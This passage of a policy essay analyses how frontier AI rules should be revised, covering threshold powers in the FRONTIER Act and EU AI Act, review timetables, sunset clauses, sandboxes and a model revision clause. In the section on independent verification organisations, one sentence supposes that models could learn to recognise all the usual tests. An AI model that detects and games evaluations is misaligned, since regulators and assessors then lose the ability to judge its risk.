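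Schrepel replies that broad language can cover new cases only while the law's basic categories still make sense. The 2021 draft of the AI Act deliberately avoided narrow technical definitions, but it still did not accommodate ChatGPT, because no interpretation of "purpose" could classify a model with hundreds of purposes.

This example proves less than he suggests. The draft defined AI broadly but relied on a narrow assumption about how people would use it. A general duty to keep risk acceptable would have covered ChatGPT from the day it launched, without amendment.

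The better objection to broad wording is that it shifts the power to revise a rule from legislators to the officials who interpret it. If a regulator accepts a 2% risk in 2026 and a 5% risk in 2028, the rule has become looser although its text is the same. A legislature has to publish an amendment and vote on it, but an interpretation can change in a private conversation between a company and an official, and outsiders may not notice until something goes wrong. Broad wording is still useful for dangers that nobody has anticipated, but officials should have to publish how they interpret it.

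### Detail, ease of change and direction

A rule's level of detail is a poor guide to how easily it can be changed, though people often call detailed rules "fixed" and broad principles "flexible". An agency can change an exact number quickly if the law allows it, while a vague sentence in a statute may stay unchanged for decades. Regulators can also loosen an adaptable rule as easily as they can tighten it, though people tend to assume it will become stricter as AI becomes more dangerous.

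| Example | Detail | Who can change it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act's computation threshold (proposed) | Exact number | An official | Upwards only, which covers fewer models |
| Amodei's waiting period (proposed) | Number of days | A qualified agency, by extending it | Stricter |
| Ban on superintelligence (proposed) | Broad definition | Congress | Either |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (dropped) | Conditional promise, with later levels largely undefined | Anthropic | Either; it became looser |

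The first two examples are both precise and adaptable, but each can change in only one direction, and the two directions are opposite. A legislator who voted for "adaptive regulation" without asking which way the rules could change might end up with either.

Companies that want fewer restrictions also argue for adaptation. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes, who both work for the AI company Norm Ai, say agencies should keep their goals, such as protecting consumers, but change requirements that don't suit advanced AI. Their argument is reasonable, since an old rule can obstruct a safe new method, but they are arguing for looser rules. Amodei would allow adaptation toward stricter rules by making federal law a minimum that states could exceed in many areas.

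The value of revising rules depends on how closely the revisions follow the evidence. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year, and there is a 30% chance that the risk it addresses is real. If it is, the rule prevents $300 million of harm a year. After two years, everyone learns whether the risk is real.

| What happens over ten years | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| The rule stays, whatever the evidence | −$100 million |
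| Officials keep it if it is useful and repeal it if it is useless | +$460 million |
| They always keep a useful rule, but fail to repeal a useless one half the time | +$180 million |
| They always repeal a useless rule, but also drop a useful one half the time | +$220 million |
| They make both mistakes half the time | −$60 million |

The third row represents Clark's ratchet, and the fourth represents a rule that bends under pressure. Revision is still worthwhile in both cases. In the last row, officials' decisions are no better than chance, and having no rule at all would be better.

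In this example, waiting two years before deciding would be worth $480 million, slightly more than acting at once. But that assumes the evidence would arrive even without the rule, and it may not if the rule is what requires companies to disclose it. The calculation also leaves out irreversible harm, which would favour acting early, and the money companies lose when a rule changes after they have prepared for it, which would favour keeping rules fixed.

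### What to fix and what to leave open

People who hold different positions agree more about particular parts of a law than about the law as a whole. The table shows roughly what each position implies, though few people would accept every entry in their column.

| Part | Fixed rules | Adaptable rules | Few rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Fix | Fix | Fix a small number |
| Liability for harm | Fix | Fix | Rely mainly on existing law |
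| Duty to report | Fix, including the deadline | Fix the duty but let the form change | Accept as a way to monitor AI |
| Capability and computation thresholds | Fix | Let an agency change them | Avoid thresholds that trigger a licence |
| Tests and safety methods | Fix a minimum | Leave open | Leave mostly to developers |

Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, would keep liability and fundamental rights in the main statute, where they are hard to change, and put computation limits and risk assessment methods in secondary rules that officials can update. Amodei proposes a similar division. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the AI rules, and an agency such as CAISSI would set the capability thresholds.

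Liability works well as a fixed rule because it doesn't depend on a particular technology. A company that carelessly harms someone can owe compensation whether its model runs in a chat window or controls a thousand agents. The duty to report incidents should also be hard to remove, since people need the reports to judge every other rule. But the definition of a reportable incident has to be easier to change. The German wiki case probably fell outside California's definition, and officials will find other gaps as agents do new things.

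Thresholds are the hardest part of the rules to classify as fixed or adaptable, because the word covers both how much danger the public will accept and which test result shows that a model exceeds that level. An agency that sets a capability threshold may be deciding both at once.

A legislature could fix the limit on risk and let an agency choose the tests. For example, it might set the maximum acceptable chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack at one in 10,000 a year. The agency could then replace a test that every model passes, but it couldn't accept a risk of one in 1,000, even if the developer's competitor had just released a similar model. The agency's estimates would be rough, because nobody can yet measure such small probabilities reliably. It would still have to publish them and explain why they were below the limit, and it would need the legislature's permission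 to raise the limit.

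## Building revision into the law

If a legislature fixes the limit on risk and lets an agency choose the tests, it also has to decide when the agency must reconsider those tests and whether the agency may loosen them. Schrepel judges a law's adaptability by whether anyone observes how it works, what triggers a revision, what route the revision takes, and whether institutions learn from the result. Legislators can choose from several instruments, which differ mainly in the trigger and the route.

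| Instrument | Example and status | What triggers it | Who decides | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rules with a deadline | FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for company frameworks (proposed) | 180 days after enactment, then yearly | Under Secretary of Commerce | Either |
| Power to move thresholds | FRONTIER Act's computation and money thresholds (proposed) | A review at least every two years | Under Secretary | Upwards only |
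| Power to move thresholds | EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations (in force) | A change in the state of the art | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Either |
| Scheduled review | SB 53's definitions (in force) | Each year from 1 January 2027 | California's legislature, after advice from a state agency | Either |
| Duty tied to the state of the art | EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images (in force) | Better safeguards appear | Developers first, then authorities and courts | Usually stricter |
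| Sunset clause | Bar on state AI laws in a June 2026 House draft (never enacted) | Three years pass | Nobody, unless Congress acts | Returns power to the states |
| Supervised trial | EU regulatory sandboxes (law in force) | A company and an authority agree a plan | National authority | Either |

### Agency rules with a deadline

The FRONTIER Act would require three sets of rules, each due within 180 days, on company frameworks, independent verification organisations (IVOs) and modifications. The agency would consider public comments before issuing each final rule with its reasons, and a company could challenge the rule in court.

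After the first 180 days, the U.S. House of Representatives text requires a yearly review of the framework rules but sets no review date for the other two sets of rules. That is a strange choice, because the rule on modifications depends on how developers change their models, and those practices may well change faster than the contents of a good framework.

Agency delays would also affect the framework and assessment requirements differently. Large developers would have to publish a framework within a year of enactment, whether or not the agency had finished the minimum requirements. But very large developers would have until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO that could take on a client to hire one. If the agency took three years to issue its first licence, the assessments might not start until the fourth year. An official who disliked the law could prevent the assessments,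 its strongest check, by never issuing a licence.

Congress could prevent this with a backstop date. For example, if no IVO had a licence 18 months after enactment, government testers could do a simpler assessment until one did.

### Which way a threshold can move

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for computation, revenue and AI spending. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* also mentions only increases, and the bill's section on rulemaking grants no power to lower the thresholds.

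There is a case for this. Without it, an official could lower the threshold and bring a start-up that had planned around it under regulation. The agency will also want to stop spending time on ordinary models that pass 10^26 operations as training runs grow.

But the criteria in the same section can support lowering a threshold as well as raising it. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and must take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the computation threshold. The Under Secretary would have to consider those advances but could act on them only by declining to raise the threshold.

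The bill would let the Under Secretary make the minimum requirements for frameworks stricter or looser. The agency could therefore require more of the large developers already covered, but it could not extend the rules to developers below the threshold.

Companies would also revise their own frameworks. A large developer would have up to 30 days after making a material change to publish a justification, so it could weaken a safeguard before explaining why. The agency's minimum requirements would limit how much it could weaken its safeguards, if the agency had set them by then.

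Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It can raise or lower the threshold, and it can also add benchmarks.

The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure that fills in or amends part of a law without a full legislative vote. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The act takes effect if neither objects within three months, according to DATUREX's copy of the rules, and either can extend that period by another three months. Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

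Article 51 has the Commission amend the threshold "when necessary", but its weakness is that it sets no date by which the Commission has to review it. The American bill requires a published decision at least every two years. A good provision would include both the Commission's power to amend the threshold and the bill's two-year deadline.

### Checking a claim about Europe

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* makes the reverse complaint about Article 7 of the AI Act, which it claims lets the Commission add uses to the list of high-risk AI systems but not remove them. If that were right, the list could only grow.

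Article 7(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, lets the Commission remove a use from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The system must no longer pose any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the removal must not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the August copy in RGPD's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* still contains the power. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) confirms that the Commission can delete uses.

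The article was wrong about the Commission's powers, but removing a use may still be harder than adding one. To add a use, the Commission must show that it falls within one of eight listed areas and is at least as risky as the uses already on the list. To remove one, it must show that protection won't fall overall, even though removing a use also removes duties meant to protect people. That will be easiest to show when another EU law already covers the same danger.

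The article also states that the Commission "may" propose amendments under Article 112(10). The European Commission's *Article 112* reads "shall, if necessary". This is a smaller mistake, because the Commission still judges what is necessary.

### Reviews on a timetable

A law can require scheduled reviews of a rule without requiring anyone to change it. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must report to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer need updating. The department can only recommend changes, so updating the definitions requires a bill.

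In Europe, the AI Act tells the AI Office to encourage reviews of codes of practice "as appropriate", which is not a date. Article 112 is more exact:

- every year, the Commission must assess the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses;
- by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to extend the areas that the high-risk list covers, and on supervision;
- by 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the whole Act.

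The yearly assessment doesn't cover the duties on frontier models. The first full scheduled review of those duties is due in 2029, four years after they began to apply.

The Commission delivered its first yearly assessment on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. It had consulted the member states, collected 547 responses from companies, researchers and others, and sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved a closer look.

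Most member states that took part saw no need to change either list. They thought it was too early to tell, because authorities couldn't yet enforce the bans and the high-risk duties hadn't started. That was reasonable, but it meant the first review could reveal very little about how the rules worked. One country suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought other laws covered the danger well enough but flagged it for monitoring.

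The assessment did find one gap in the existing bans, which didn't cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Seven weeks later, the EU banned these systems in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble refers to the duty of review. The same amending law postponed the high-risk duties, and legislators were already negotiating it when the assessment came out. A review is much more likely to change the law quickly if a suitable bill is already under negotiation.

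### How much can change between reviews

The incident data in the Commission's assessment ended on 31 May 2025, so it was almost a year old at publication. Whether that matters depends on how fast the technology changes.

One rough measure of a model's capability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

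METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR's figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version in which the model must succeed 80% of the time.

| Time between revisions | Where it appears | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
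|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | FRONTIER Act's first rules | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | Review of framework rules; SB 53; EU lists | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | FRONTIER Act's thresholds | 64 times | 11 times |
| 4 years | Evaluation of the whole AI Act | About 4,100 times | About 116 times |

The last row is a calculation, not a forecast. Even the recent measurements are uncertain. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level in the spring of 2026. METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

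The danger a model poses depends on the subject it is working on, what it has access to, and which safeguards work, so task length isn't a measure of risk. A model that can work alone for 64 hours isn't 64 times as dangerous as one that can work for an hour. It may spend those hours on harmless work such as cleaning up a database, whereas an expert could write down the missing step in a recipe for a pathogen in ten minutes. Figures on growth in task length are useful mainly for judging how quickly test results and assumptions go out of date.

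The review interval also understates the delay. A rule can be out of date for the full interval plus the time it takes to write a new rule and bring it into effect. Suppose the Under Secretary reviews the framework rules once a year and takes six months to replace them. A problem that appears just after one review could last 18 months, during which the time horizon would grow about 23-fold at the faster rate and 6-fold at the slower one.

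In the worst case, an update to the FRONTIER Act's coverage thresholds would take about three years to arrive: two years between reviews, perhaps six months to write the rule, and at least 180 days before it takes effect. If the computation needed for a dangerous skill halves each year, it would fall to an eighth in that time.

It makes sense to keep a yearly timetable for reviews and add triggers for an early one, such as a serious incident or a test that several models pass easily. Reviewing everything every month would leave an agency little time for other work.

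### Duties that follow the state of the art

What a duty requires can also change without anyone amending the law. The new EU ban covers AI systems made to produce the prohibited images, as well as general systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Developers therefore have to improve their safeguards as better filters appear. The preamble guides judges but doesn't impose duties by itself.

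The two conditions work well together. If the law required only the state of the art, developers could comply by all using the same bad filter. If it required only results, a developer with an unusual system might face a standard that nobody knows how to meet.

The FRONTIER Act would apply a similar idea to assessors. To get a licence, an IVO would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in frontier models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete for verifying that a developer controls catastrophic risk.

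Requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence when its methods become obsolete could backfire. A sudden advance might make every IVO's methods obsolete at once, perhaps because models had learned to recognise all the usual tests. The Under Secretary would then have to revoke every licence just when outside assessment was most useful. A better rule would give the IVOs 60 days to improve their methods and have government testers assess models in the meantime.

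Somebody also has to decide what counts as the state of the art, and each developer has an interest in describing its own safeguards as the best available. An agency could publish a list of current good practice every six months, which would make the duty more predictable while still letting it change.

### Sunset clauses

A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it, so deadlock ends the law, whereas it would leave an ordinary law in force.

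The main recent example is a proposal for temporary federal preemption of state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models but left state laws on the use of AI in force. The bar would have ended three years after enactment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

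The time limit didn't satisfy the critics. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". He objected that the draft would turn the current minimum into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms. Three years is long enough for the time horizon to grow about 35 times, even at the slower rate.

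Still, a three-year bar is better than a permanent one, because Congress would have to show that the federal system worked before extending the bar. The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced seven weeks later, narrowed the bar to transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the official summary mentions no end date. States would have kept more freedom at first than under the three-year bar, but they might never have regained the rest.

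Drafters should put sunsets on powers and exemptions that they would be happy to lose if legislators deadlocked over renewal. The bill sensibly does this with emergency orders, which expire unless the Secretary makes a new finding. A sunset on the duty to report incidents would be a mistake, because a company that wanted to stop reporting would only have to delay the renewal vote.

The June draft also put a time limit on funding, authorising $100 million a year for CAISI only for 2027 to 2029. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, the preemption would have expired as the funding ran out. If Congress had then deadlocked, the states would have regained their powers and CAISI, the federal testing body, would have had to look for new funding.

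### Trying out a rule

The AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, which are legal arrangements, unlike the closed computer environments in which developers test agents. A company agrees on a plan with an authority, develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time, and receives a report at the end. The company does not face administrative fines if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any harm.

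The European Commission expects sandboxes to reveal gaps in the AI Act and disagreements about its meaning. That is plausible for products such as hiring software, but frontier disasters are too rare for regulators to learn much about preventing them this way.

A trial could still measure how much a rule burdens developers and how many faults it helps them find. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Suppose three developers wait 60 days under supervision, record when they discover each serious fault, and find 15 in the first two weeks. The longer wait is probably worthwhile if they find another 12 in the remaining six and a half weeks, but harder to defend if they find only one more. The developers would have to search equally hard throughout, or the later weeks could look useless only because they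 had searched less.

### What happened in other fields

Regulators have tried to plan for revision before. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveyed US environmental, health and safety programmes and found few that both committed to revisiting their rules and tried to produce the knowledge a revision would need.

A review needs new evidence, or it will mostly repeat the old argument. The Commission's first assessment had this problem because there was no enforcement to learn from.

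The US did plan ahead in regulating air pollution. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. Yet the agency revised its standards for fine particles and soot in 1987, 1997, 2006 and 2012, six to ten years apart. The 1997 revision followed a lawsuit by the American Lung Association over the missed deadline.

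The deadline didn't keep the agency on time, but it let outsiders sue to enforce it, and the standards got stricter as the science improved. A frontier AI law would need the same right to sue and much shorter delays.

*Adaptive Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener 2019) distinguishes revisions that an official decides on from revisions that follow automatically from a formula or trigger. Automatic revisions happen on schedule even when the regulator is short of staff, but a bad formula can go uncorrected for years. Automatic revision would suit the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds, which could rise with inflation every January. It would work much less well for the computation threshold, because experts disagree about how fast algorithms are improving.

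### Why revisions don't happen

The easiest mistake is to make revision optional. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* finds that six of eight recent EU digital laws have clauses such as "where appropriate" that let the Commission avoid reviewing or changing the law. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision, so if it is busy or unwilling, national authorities that have noticed a problem can do little except write to it.

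Staffing is another problem, because under the FRONTIER Act one office would write three sets of rules, license and supervise the IVOs, read incident reports, keep a register of developers, and review the thresholds. The office would charge large developers a fee to cover the register, but the section on registration doesn't extend that fee to the threshold reviews. The June draft was more realistic in one respect, because it would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

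American courts may also stop an agency from revising a rule. For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They still respect powers that Congress has clearly given an agency.

This affects some parts of the FRONTIER Act more than others. The bill tells the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification", so a court should give the agency considerable latitude in defining that term. It gives no comparable instruction for "loss of control", the term that determines whether developers must report many incidents. If the agency read the phrase to cover agents posting on a public wiki, a judge could disagree. A judge is also unlikely to find that a power to "increase" a threshold includes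 a power to reduce it.

Vague wording can leave both an agency's power to update the rules and its duty to do so in doubt. A court may accept "update as appropriate", since the Supreme Court mentioned "appropriate" as a word that leaves agencies some flexibility, but the phrase also lets an agency decide that no update is appropriate. Congress has to state both the power and the duty clearly.

### A sample revision clause

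A federal frontier AI law could include the clause below, which assumes that the law sets a limit on risk, creates an investigation board separate from the agency, and bars some state laws.

> (1) By 1 March each year, the agency shall publish a review of every threshold, required test and definition of a reportable incident under this Act, using the incident reports, audits and test results of the previous year. (2) The agency shall also complete a review within 60 days if the investigation board requests one, if an incident seriously harms anyone outside the developer, or if models from two developers score above 90% on a required test. (3) After a review, the agency may by regulation raise or lower a threshold, replace a test, or widen or narrow the definition of a reportable incident, but it may not raise the limit on risk. (4) Before exempting a developer or relaxing a duty, the agency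 shall publish its evidence that risk will stay below the limit, with the board's written opinion. (5) A change takes effect 180 days after publication, or after 30 days if the agency finds in writing that a longer wait would expose the public to serious harm. (6) If a review is more than 90 days late, all existing duties continue, a state attorney general or an affected person may ask a court to order its completion, and the bar on state laws is suspended until the agency publishes the review. (7) Developers above the highest spending threshold shall pay a yearly fee that covers the cost of these reviews.

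The fixed date in March stops the agency from deciding that a review isn't appropriate in a given year. Naming the evidence gives the agency something new to consider, which the first European assessment largely lacked.

The early review is there because scheduled reviews are far apart. A request from the board can trigger it, since the agency may not want to admit that its own rule has failed. The 90% score also triggers a review but doesn't change any duty, so a flawed benchmark would waste some time but wouldn't exempt anyone.

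The third paragraph lists each of the agency's powers so that a court doesn't have to guess them after *Loper Bright*. It lets the agency raise or lower thresholds, but leaves Congress to decide how much danger the public must accept.

The requirements for relaxing a rule are stricter than those for tightening one because companies will usually have the money and the motive to ask for looser rules. But relaxing a rule has to remain possible, or the agency will be left with useless ones. When a rule is tightened, the 180-day wait is the main protection for developers, since it gives them time to hire people or change their systems.

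The penalty for lateness is the most unusual part. If the work is late, the states could write their own rules. Like keeping state laws in force until a federal system works, this gives developers a reason to help the agency, for example when it asks for staff. It also gives a hostile administration less to gain from neglecting the work.

The fee keeps the reviews funded even if the agency's budget is cut one year. If the agency spent $20 million a year on them and five developers paid equally, each would owe $4 million a year. The fee should cover only the recorded cost of the reviews, so that the agency can't collect more by keeping more rules.
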